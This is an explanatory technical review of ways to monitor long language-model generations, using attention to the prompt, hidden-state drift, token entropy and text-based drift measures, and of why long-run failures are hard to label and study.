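# Monitoring language models over long generations: attention to the prompt, hidden-state drift and token entropy

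## How a model writes a long text and what can be read off as it does

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token it produces becomes part of its input for the next. As the answer grows, more of that input is the model's own writing. Most long answers remain coherent, but some drift from the instructions, and others end up repeating one sentence until they reach a length limit. Monitoring a long generation means recording numbers while the model is still writing, in the hope of noticing such problems before a reader would.

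Researchers have mostly recorded how much of the model's attention falls on the prompt, how far its internal state has moved since the prompt ended, and how spread out its predictions for the next token are. In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) compute all three at every token and add them into a single score, the Fatigue Index. They tested nine open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on runs of at most 120 tokens, about a paragraph. Much of the evidence on internal signals comes from work at roughly this scale, but models in daily use routinely write thousands of tokens at a time.

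### The generation loop

A token is a word or a piece of a word. In English, most tokens are close to whole words. Words in other languages are split into more pieces. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. The prompt is the text the model receives at the start. The context is all the text available to the model at a given moment, which is the prompt plus whatever it has written so far.

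Given the prompt "So long and thanks for", the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example with only four words, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software draws one word at random according to those probabilities. If it draws "all", that word joins the context and the network runs again on "So long and thanks for all", now giving "the" a probability of 0.77. The loop continues until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. A run is one uninterrupted generation, from the end of the prompt to the last token,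 and step t is the point at which the model produces its t-th token.

This loop never deletes a token. A model can write a correction after a bad token, but the token usually stays in the context and keeps influencing what follows.

The operator can also change how random the draw is by dividing the scores by a number, the temperature, before the softmax. This sharpens or flattens the distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. Always taking the most probable token is called greedy decoding, which according to Jurafsky and Martin tends to give generic and often quite repetitive text. Results about repetition therefore depend partly on the decoding settings, which are worth checking.

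### What happens inside one step

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, which are stacks of layers. An earlier draft chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025) puts the usual number at anywhere from 12 to 96 or more. At each token position the model holds a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer of 2017), and every layer adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in one line:

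h(layer) = h(layer below) + attention output + feed-forward output

The hidden state is the vector that a layer holds at one position. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so the prompt can affect the computation at step 5,000 only through attention, either directly or through the tokens in between.

Attention works by comparison. The model derives a "query" vector from the current position i and a "key" vector from every position j that it can see, which means position i itself and everything before it. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the vectors' length (the number of entries, d), and applies softmax:

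α(i, j) = softmax over j ≤ i of ( q(i) · k(j) / √d )

The attention weights α are positive, sum to one over the visible tokens, and set how much each earlier position contributes to the update at position i. The prompt's share is the sum of the weights on its tokens. Because the total is fixed, that share tends to fall as the text grows (dilution), and a few tokens, usually including the first, receive a lot of weight while carrying little information (attention sinks).

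Each layer also has several attention heads, which make this comparison in parallel with different learned parameters. The original transformer had eight per layer. A single step of a large model can therefore yield hundreds or thousands of weight distributions, so "attention to the prompt" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which ones to average. Marwah and colleagues average only the heads of the last layer.

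After the last layer the model rescales the top hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, and from there softmax gives the next-token distribution. Each quantity becomes available at its own point in the step:

| Quantity | When it exists during step t | What an observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Inside each layer, while the model processes the newest token in the context | Access to the network's internals |
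| Hidden states | After each layer | Access to the network's internals |
| Next-token distribution | After the last layer, before the draw | Logits or output probabilities |
| The token itself | After the draw | The text |

An observer with full access can thus see the internal signals for step t before token t exists, which gives only one token of warning. A longer warning has to come from how the signals change over many steps.

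What researchers can measure also depends on their access to the model. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own machine and record all of this, but the maker of a closed model usually lets users only send prompts and receive text, sometimes with a few probabilities attached. Marwah and colleagues list this restriction among the limits of their index. GPT-4 did not expose its output probabilities when Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) did their experiments for *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, so they estimated its uncertainty by sampling several answers to each question.

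### Token entropy and log loss

Token entropy measures how spread out the next-token distribution is:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and with the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. If four tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible, H is 1.39 nats. If the four probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, H drops to 0.17. Raising e to the power of H gives roughly the effective number of options, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

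The "So long and thanks for" distribution has an entropy of 1.21 nats. At a temperature of 0.5 the same logits give about 0.93, and at 0.1 about 0.19. The network's computation is the same in all three cases, so entropy figures from two papers are comparable only if both teams computed them at the same point, before or after applying the temperature.

A model can put nearly all its probability on a wrong token, so low entropy does not mean that it is right. Entropy can also be high when the model has the answer, because some of the entropy at any step comes from the different ways to phrase it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a measure based on exact wording counts "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as different outputs, although they answer the question identically.

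Log loss needs a text to compare against. It is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens which actually come next in that text:

log loss = −(1/T) Σ ln p(actual token at step t)

If the text continues "all the", the model gave those words probabilities of 0.44 and 0.77. The negative natural logs of these are 0.82 and 0.26, and the log loss is their average, 0.54 nats per token. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the log loss, here about 1.7. Log loss is measured on the real text, whereas entropy is the log loss expected if the model's probabilities are correct. When a model is confident but wrong about a token, its entropy is low and its log loss is high.

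### Free generation and teacher forcing

In free generation, the model continues from its own sampled tokens, as in normal use. In teacher forcing, an experimenter feeds it an already written continuation and records only its predictions or internal states.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the fixed continuation is "Canberra, which lies inland". A weak model running freely might sample "Sydney", and its next words would then probably describe a coastal city. Under teacher forcing, the same model may still give "Sydney" the higher probability, and its loss on "Canberra" will be high, but the experimenter puts "Canberra" into the context regardless, so the next prediction starts from correct text. Teacher forcing resembles the guessing game Claude Shannon used around 1950 to study English, in which a player guesses a text piece by piece and learns the right answer after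 every miss. Developers also use teacher forcing to pretrain language models.

Teacher forcing processes the whole continuation in a single pass, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) illustrates with a three-token answer. Two models can also be run on exactly the same text, so a difference in their hidden states cannot come from a difference in the text. But the model's own mistakes never enter its context, and those mistakes are a large part of what one wants to study in long runs. In free generation they do enter, along with every change of topic and style, so it is hard to tell which of these changed the signal.

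Results from the two settings can differ greatly. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) plotted the entropy of the t-th generated word for GPT-2 and for an LSTM, an older type of network. The entropy would stay flat for a perfectly calibrated model, but it climbed for both, even though both predicted human text well one word at a time. This is less surprising given the paper's bound on the gap between a model's log loss on real text and the average entropy per word of its own text, because the bound grows with the square root of the length. The bound rules out nothing once the model's excess loss per word reaches about one divided by the length, a level that would still make it a very good model. The paper also shows that no better bound exists in the worst case. A good teacher-forced score is therefore weak evidence about a long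 free run.

### A run as a series of values

An ordinary evaluation gives one score to the finished output, while tracking a run gives a value at each step. The order of these values carries information that an average loses. For example, two runs could both average 2 nats of entropy, one holding steady and the other falling from 3 to 1. The second run may be narrowing towards a loop or towards a correct answer, which is part of why such a series is hard to interpret.

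Such a series may show a slow trend or a sudden jump. The timing of the change also matters, because only an alarm before the first bad token leaves time to prevent the failure by stopping or redirecting the run. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses the profile of uncertainty over a worked answer to predict whether the answer is correct, and finds the profile informative relatively early in the generation.

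"Drift" is a confusing word here, because engineers who maintain deployed systems already use it to mean that a service's behavior changes from one month to the next, perhaps because the provider replaced the model or users started asking different questions. Within a single run, the model's weights stay fixed, and only the context and the activations computed from it change, over seconds or minutes. A weekly test suite of short prompts could therefore catch a bad model update but miss every run whose output degrades after 3,000 tokens.

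### AUROC and rank correlation

Most results on monitors are reported as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen failing run higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 1 is perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and a value well below 0.5 means the monitor tends to score healthy runs higher. Farquhar and colleagues tested answers of about a sentence and found average AUROCs of 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.790 for entropy over meanings, across 30 combinations of tasks and models.

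AUROC doesn't show how many alarms would be false. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) makes this criticism, a common one in medicine, about rare complications after surgery. If 10 runs in 1,000 fail, a monitor that flags 90% of the failing runs and 10% of the healthy ones will raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

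If every step after the first error counts as "failed", late steps are labelled failed more often than early ones, and any measure that rises with length will appear to detect failure. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) measured this effect on four models (a Qwen, a Llama, a Mistral and Phi-4). The step number alone reached an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.74, while the self-monitoring scores under test reached between 0.50 and 0.56 when only steps at the same position were compared. Prompt attention and hidden-state drift both tend to change with length whether or not anything is going wrong, so an AUROC of 0.7 pooled over all steps may reflect only the step number.

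Rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ, measures whether two quantities rise together. It replaces each value with its rank and computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. The result is 1 if the orderings agree completely, −1 if they are reversed and near 0 if there is no consistent rise or fall. The relation need not be a straight line. For example, if four runs have monitor scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and repeat 5%, 6%, 40% and 41% of their text, ρ is exactly 1. When the monitor score is an average over the whole run, even a ρ of 1 does not show whether the score moved before the repetition began or because of it.

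## Why long-run failure is harder to study than a wrong short answer

To compute an AUROC, a researcher needs runs labeled as failing or healthy. To show that an alarm came early, the researcher also needs to know where each failing run went wrong. Short answers are easy to label. If someone asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Sydney", a grader can see within a second that the answer is wrong. A 3,000-token report on Australian cities might name the right capital, get two populations wrong, correct one of them later and abandon the requested format halfway through. A grader then has to decide whether the run failed and, if so, where.

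### Finding where a run went wrong

Most of the evidence on this comes from agents, models that work through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. The record of one attempt, called a trajectory, joins many separate generations. A "step" in a trajectory is one recorded action or message, not one token.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected 1,140 failed trajectories, averaging 156 steps, from tasks such as fixing software, planning trips and using websites. Computer science students read them and marked the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. When two students marked the same trajectory, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Two experts then reviewed the disagreements, so the final labels should be more reliable than these figures suggest,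 but producing one label per trajectory took a lot of reading.

One example from the dataset shows why readers disagree. At step 73, an agent planning a trip recorded a nightly lodging price as the price for two nights. A later check corrected a mistake in the food and activity budget but left the lodging total unchanged. Across the dataset, the decisive error occurs a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28.4% of trajectories it occurs more than 100 steps before the end.

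Long trajectories also contain many errors that turn out not to matter. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked every error in 50 failed trajectories. They found 381, or 7.62 per trajectory, of which only one per trajectory was critical. The agents later repaired 61.9% of the others. Another 6.6% were never repaired but had no consequences. For example, one agent counted four search results as two, but nothing later depended on the count. A monitor that flagged every error would therefore flag many that the agent would later fix anyway.

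In the same team's larger dataset, annotators agreed less on coding tasks, which averaged 120 steps, than on customer-service and tool-use tasks, which averaged 29. Kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.67 for coding and 0.91 for the other tasks. Length may explain the difference, but coding may also be harder to judge.

The onset of failure also depends on the labelling rules. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) does not count a search that returns nothing useful as an error the first time, because trying things out is legitimate, but it counts every repetition. A stricter rule would move the onset back to the first search. Zhang and colleagues list datasets that mark the earliest decisive error, the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, or the first visible sign of trouble. An alarm between the decisive error and the first visible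 sign is late if the onset is the error and early if it is the sign.

Models cannot yet take over this labelling. Zhang and colleagues tested six methods with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, and the best found the exact step in 24.1% of trajectories. The other five found it in 2.8% to 13.2%, compared with 30% to 36% on an older dataset from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (2025), where trajectories have about 22 steps. Larger judges do not obviously solve the problem. When Qi and colleagues simply asked Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the critical step in the 120-step coding trajectories, each was right 17.4% of the time.

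### How errors compound

Suppose that every step succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the whole. Then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ, and success falls to a level s at

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| p per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at which half the runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
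| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

For p close to 1, the half-success length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes that length ten times longer. Short tests are bad at detecting such differences. On 100 one-step questions, a model with p = 0.99 makes no mistakes 37% of the time, and would then look as good as one with p = 0.999.

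Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains on short benchmarks can hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish. They present it only as an illustration, and note that Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If errors really are independent and fatal, a model with p = 0.99 per token would almost never produce a correct 5,000-token answer. A 50% chance of a correct answer at that length would require an error rate below about one in 7,000 tokens.

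They are usually neither. Agents repair many of their errors, and Qi and colleagues found this even in trajectories that later failed. Runs also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all runs are easy, with p = 1, and the other half have p = 0.98. The average is 0.99, but 57% of runs get through 100 steps, compared with 37% if every run had p = 0.99. Among runs still free of errors, the error rate would appear to fall over time as the hard runs drop out.

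Real tasks look more like this mixture than like repeated tosses of one coin. METR, an organization that tests frontier models, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. It reports each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

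A constant error rate per minute of human work does not fit the data either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the time horizon, attributes the horizon's growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, and the formula does not account for the latter.

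### A model's own errors as input

The formula also assumes that p stays the same throughout a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task so simple that planning and knowledge should not matter. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. These short replies stay in the context, which grows with each turn. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

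The experiment tested Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models of 4 to 27 billion, with 100 samples each and no written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half the samples within 15 turns. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be about 4.5% per turn, which does not fit a nearly perfect first turn. The models made almost no errors when looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers in separate tests. The errors came from having to keep the total up to date as well.

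Another measure, turn accuracy, counts a reply as correct if it changes the previous total by the right amount, even when that total was wrong. One mistake therefore does not make all later replies count as errors. Turn accuracy still fell as the conversation went on.

The drop in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes accumulating in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past replies with artificial ones in the same format, with a chosen share of wrong totals. They measured accuracy at turn 100, so the length was the same in every condition. With an error-free history, accuracy was below its level at the first turn, which is an effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong replies rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more mistakes when its context already contains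 its own mistakes.

Larger models handle long histories better, but they are no better at handling errors in those histories. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they got worse as the team added errors to it. One possible reason is that pretraining trains models to continue a text's existing pattern, so they follow a history full of wrong sums with more wrong sums.

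Thinking mode removed the effect. In this mode, the model writes out its reasoning before each reply, as reinforcement learning trained it to do, and the software then deletes that reasoning from the history. Qwen3 models in thinking mode kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier reply was wrong. The reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or the fresh reasoning at each turn may have made earlier replies matter less. The reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which fits the second explanation. Merely prompting Gemma3 to reason step by step did not help in the same way. Asking models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because the checking used up context and introduced errors.

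Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer when Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in context, and shorter windows helped more. This is weaker evidence for self-conditioning than the edited histories, since a short window reduces the length of the context as well as removing old errors. The short window also works only because the task needs nothing from earlier turns except the last total. A model writing a report would still need the first half to write the second.

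It is unclear how much of this carries over to ordinary work. The team read annotations of failed agent trajectories and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that need research), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that these judgments are rough, because it is often debatable whether a step was correct. For open-ended text, accumulated error is one possible explanation for the rising entropy that Braverman and colleagues found.

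### Separating one kind of error from another

A running total mixes several abilities in one score. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored three of them separately in a task with 400 short messages. Each message holds a record with a code, two integers and a random token. The model must number the record, repeat the code in capitals, add the integers and copy the token. If the code appeared earlier, it must report a duplicate instead. The model's replies, including any mistakes, go into the history. The main model was Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, run with 20 seeds (different sets of records) on each of two machines. The context never exceeded about 24,400 tokens.

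Serval measures the hazard, which is the chance of an error at a given message if the model has not yet made an error of that kind. Plotting the number of error-free runs would be less useful, because that curve falls whether the error rate is constant or rising.

On the first machine, the hazard of an error in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.0019 in the first 200 messages to 0.011 afterwards. The second machine gave nearly the same result. Errors in adding the integers and copying the code stayed at about 0.4% per message, though the data are also consistent with a moderate increase. The counter that numbers the records made no errors in 8,000 messages on either machine.

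The first result is more complicated than memory fading with time. The model missed duplicates of codes from 5 or 40 messages earlier about as often late in the run (4 of 100) as early (7 of 120). The extra errors came partly from repeats at distances of 150 and 300 messages, which can only occur late. The rest were false alarms, where the model reported a new code as a duplicate, and these rose from 1 in 3,860 new codes early in the run to 39 in 3,740 late. More codes had accumulated by then, so confusion between them is a plausible cause, but the design cannot separate it from the effects of time and context length.

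Self-conditioning is probably not the whole explanation. When Serval counted only messages with no earlier error of any kind, the duplicate hazard still rose after message 200. That comparison is based on five late errors per machine, so it is only suggestive.

The counter looked perfectly reliable until Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each message. It then failed in all 20 seeds on both machines, while the other simple operations showed no clear change. A shorter block listing the codes already seen made the counter fail sooner, at a median of 18 messages compared with 114 for the irrelevant text, so the amount of added text cannot be the only cause.

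Serval also added 10 to the counter in one of the model's own past replies. In all 20 seeds, the model continued from the wrong number and never returned to the right one. When the true number appeared before every later message, all 20 recovered within two messages. In a later test with irrelevant text before each message, a repeated reminder of this kind prevented every counter error, while 19 of 20 seeds had errors with neutral text of the same length.

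A counter that is off by 10 and then goes up by one each time has made one mistake, and every update after it is correct. Sinha and colleagues' turn accuracy would count a single error in such a run. A grader that compares each number with the true one would mark every later line wrong, and by that standard 5,072 of 8,000 lines were wrong under the irrelevant text. The two sets of labels would give very different results for a monitor tested on these runs. Serval's original scoring also gave each line only one error type, so a wrong counter hid any other mistake on the same line. Serval rescored everything after an outside review.

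### Length, position and content

The slight decline after an error-free history suggests that length alone hurts performance. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put filler between the facts and the question in short math, coding and general-knowledge problems, then checked whether the model could still repeat each problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could repeat 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than without filler.

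Essays used as filler might distract a model, so they were replaced with blank space, and then attention to the filler was blocked entirely. With attention blocked, the model can see exactly the same words as in the short problem, and only their positions differ. Llama's accuracy at adding three listed numbers still fell from 97% to 47% with 30,000 blocked tokens, and its accuracy on grade-school math fell from 86.1% to 66.5%. Mistral-7B also declined on every task. When the filler was blank space, accuracy still fell even with the facts moved next to the question.

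The closed models in the study generally lost less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o dropped 7 points on grade-school math and did not drop on the addition task, while Gemini 2.0 improved by about 6 points on the math. All of these models are now old, and length barely affected the large models that Sinha and colleagues tested over 100 turns, so the effect may be small in current frontier models. It still matters for monitoring, because most work on internal signals uses open models of about the size at which the effect was large.

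Du and colleagues lengthened the input, but in a long generation the model writes the added text itself. By token 5,000, the position is late, the topic has moved on from the opening, and the context includes any errors made so far. These three things change together in an ordinary free run. Experiments can separate some of them. Editing the earlier text can vary the errors while holding length fixed, and adding filler that the model is blocked from attending to can vary position while holding the visible words fixed. If a signal at step 5,000 differs from the same signal at step 100, a sensible first comparison is with healthy runs at step 5,000, though the runs will still differ in content.

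### Different prompts produce different texts

Comparing two prompts runs into a similar problem. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an instruction to write formally still affects a model after 1,000 tokens, and compares hidden states at step 1,000 from runs with and without the instruction. The two texts will have diverged early on, so by then one may be about costs while the other is still about history. Because hidden states depend heavily on the words just before them, the difference in states could come entirely from those words.

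Even two runs from the same prompt can diverge in this way once they draw different tokens. Averaging over many runs per prompt removes these accidental differences and leaves the real effect of the prompt, but that includes its indirect effect through the text already generated. An instruction that shaped the first paragraph and had no direct influence afterwards could still leave a clear average difference at step 1,000, because the later text follows from the first paragraph. The average difference therefore doesn't measure whether the model is still using its instructions.

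Sinha and colleagues partly avoid this by editing the histories themselves and changing only the share of wrong totals. Researchers can compare prompts in a similar way with teacher forcing, feeding the model the same fixed continuation after each prompt.

### Few failures at high cost

Better models fail less often, which makes their failures harder to study. When Serval repeated the ledger task with Qwen3-32B, 18 of 20 seeds had no duplicate error after message 173, and the other two accounted for all the errors. Two errors were too few to distinguish the 32-billion-parameter model from the 14-billion one. Even zero failures in 20 runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 17% at the 95% confidence level.

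If one run in 100 fails, a researcher needs about 5,000 runs to collect 50 failures. At 5,000 tokens per run, that is 25 million tokens. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, storing every hidden state at two bytes per number would take about 6.5 terabytes. Attention weights would take much more space, since each head produces one weight for every token in the context at every step. A researcher can store summaries instead, but must then know in advance which ones will matter.

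Stronger models are expensive to run even without recording internal data. Sinha and colleagues used 100 samples per small model but only 20 to 50 per frontier model because of the cost. METR says a time-horizon evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks. It does not report horizons at 99% reliability, partly because doing so would require many more tasks. Timing people is also expensive, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

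Shorter tasks no longer measure the strongest models well. In May 2026, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described AI R&D-relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Each model's time horizon is also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Success on everyday work can also be lower than a horizon suggests. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take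 four to eight.

A 16-hour horizon measures how hard a task is for a person, not how long a model writes. Agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed, so there is no fixed conversion from hours into tokens. Still, the runs used in research on internal signals are far shorter than such tasks. Much of that research uses runs of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and Marwah and colleagues stopped at 120. At that length, a model has little time to build up errors of its own, let alone repair them.

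## Measuring drift from the text itself

Measures that use only the text can supply the failure labels for testing internal signals, and they also work on closed models. Most of them follow a conversation in which the model generates each reply in a separate run, so "early" and "late" usually refer to turns rather than tokens.

### Checking facts along a text

The simplest case is a text made of claims that someone can check one by one. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, had LLaMa2-70B write biographies of 500 people. A second model split each biography into single facts, about 44 on average, and checked them against Wikipedia. To measure whether the wrong facts come late, the team tries every point k at which the list could be cut in two:

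score = max over k of ½ × (share of correct facts among the first k + share of wrong facts among the rest)

The drift point is the cut that best separates correct facts before it from wrong facts after it. In the paper's worked example, 88% of the facts before the cut are correct and 78% of those after it are wrong, so the score is the average of the two, 0.83.

LLaMa2-70B averaged 0.78. Spataru and colleagues expected about 0.5 for a text with no clear order, but that is too low, because the formula uses whichever cut gives the highest score. Ten facts that alternate between right and wrong, starting with a right one, would also score 0.78 if the formula allows a cut after the first fact, because the one fact before the cut is right and five of the nine after it are wrong. All nine models in the study averaged between 0.76 and 0.79, although their share of correct facts ranged from 25% to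 54%, which also suggests that part of the score comes from the formula. The team's shuffling test, which measures how often a random order of the same facts would score as high, is better evidence of drift. More than 40% of the biographies scored significantly higher than chance.

It is less clear why the late facts are worse. A biography usually opens with what is best known about a person, such as their occupation, then moves on to details. In 37% of the biographies, the drift point fell within the first tenth of the facts. This looks more like a model running out of knowledge than a gradual effect of length.

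Whatever the cause, stopping early helps:

| When the text stops | Facts per text | Share correct | Correct facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the length limit | 44 | 44.6% | 100% |
| At the drift point | 10 | 81.7% | 42% |
| When other versions disagree | 13 | 67.6% | 46% |
| When the end token is among the five most probable | 14 | 58.0% | 43% |

Stopping at the drift point requires knowing which facts are wrong, so it only shows what perfect detection could achieve, and even that loses 58% of the correct facts. The third method can be used in practice. The model writes three more versions of the biography, and the software stops the text once a sentence's inconsistency with them is 50% higher than the first sentence's. This uses roughly ten times as much computation as watching for the end token.

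Spataru and colleagues also compared average token entropy, an internal signal, with their fact labels. Over 4,516 sentences, entropy had little correlation with accuracy, while disagreement with the other versions had a correlation of −0.41.

This kind of fact-checking works only when a reference source exists. It may count a true fact as wrong if the fact is missing from Wikipedia, and it cannot score most of a story or a computer program.

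### Asking the same questions during a session

A researcher can instead interrupt a session with a fixed question and see whether the answer changes. The interruption would normally become part of the context and could affect everything after it. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by copying the session at a chosen point, asking the question in the copy and then discarding the copy.

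Their main questions ask coding models about themselves. Asked for its favorite programming language in a fresh chat, a model typically replies that it has no preferences. After hours of debugging it may simply answer "Python". A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores each reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). Ding and colleagues compare the real session with meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure:

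drift gap = average over questions of (score after filler − score after the real session)

Twenty-three models from ten organizations received the same session of 1,242 user turns, and nearly all of them were tested at 12 points along it. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the models. Among those tested at all 12 points, it ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Claude had written that session, however, so most of the models were reading another model's transcript and may have picked up Claude's manner from it. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested how any of the 23 models drifts over its own work.

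The gap also did not grow during sessions. Across 57 sessions donated by developers, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the tested model, it was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. *Drift No More?* (2025) similarly models drift as settling at a level instead of growing without limit. Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, produced a comparable gap. The measure therefore seems to respond more to coding work in the context than to anything that happens during a session.

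This may also explain why the gap changed by only −0.03 on average over 169 compactions, in which a coding tool replaces older messages with a summary to save space. A summary of coding work is still about coding work, so there was perhaps little reason to expect compaction to reset the gap.

The measured gap depends heavily on the judge. It averaged 0.165 over the 57 sessions with the main judge, but when five judge models scored the replies, the average gap was positive for some judges and not for others. The judges' rankings of the models by drift were more consistent.

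Whether naming a favorite language is a failure is also debatable. A more practical test is to ask for one command with no introduction or formatting, which a program can check without a judge. After the real session, most violations came from the four Anthropic models. Several other models kept to the format but wrote far more than they did after filler, over ten times as much in the most extreme cases. Many newer models pass this kind of test almost every time.

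Direct questions can also miss drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models gave stable answers about an assigned character when asked directly, but moved away from it in ordinary conversation. Four judge models therefore rated the conversation itself. Models played students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, and the judges filled in an 18-item clinical questionnaire after every four turns. Reminders sent only when the ratings had drifted worked no better than reminders sent on a fixed schedule. Telling the model which behaviors to correct reduced drift by 87%, but the same judges supplied both the targets and the final ratings, so the model may partly have been adjusting to the judges.

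### Distance between early and late text

Embedding distance can measure drift without a fact-checker or a judge. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, use this to track whether a model keeps up an assigned character. Adapting a method from Kenneth Li and colleagues' 2024 work on instruction drift, they ask fixed questions about the character's concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and again after turn t. With E for the embedding,

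drift at turn t = 1 − cos( E(answer before the conversation), E(answer after turn t) )

The character then talks to a second model for up to 20 messages. A common failure is "echoing", in which one model starts to speak in its partner's role. To prevent this, Luo and Laban relabeled the history given to each model to mark which messages were its own and which were its partner's. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, human annotators found echoing in 82% of conversations under the ordinary labels and in none under the new ones. Average embedding drift fell by only 0.024 to 0.042, depending on the question, so embedding distance can change little even when behavior changes a lot.

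Repeating the same question keeps the topic of the answers fixed, but the right answer can still change. A character who asks for help with a problem should describe it differently once it is solved.

*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* (2025) proposes an Intent Drift Score that combines semantic, structural and temporal signals into one number. *SAHOO* (2026) describes a similar mixture of embedding distance, vocabulary, formatting and variation between repeated outputs. The Intent Drift Score is prefix-monotone, which means that it never falls as the conversation grows:

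score(first t + 1 turns) ≥ score(first t turns)

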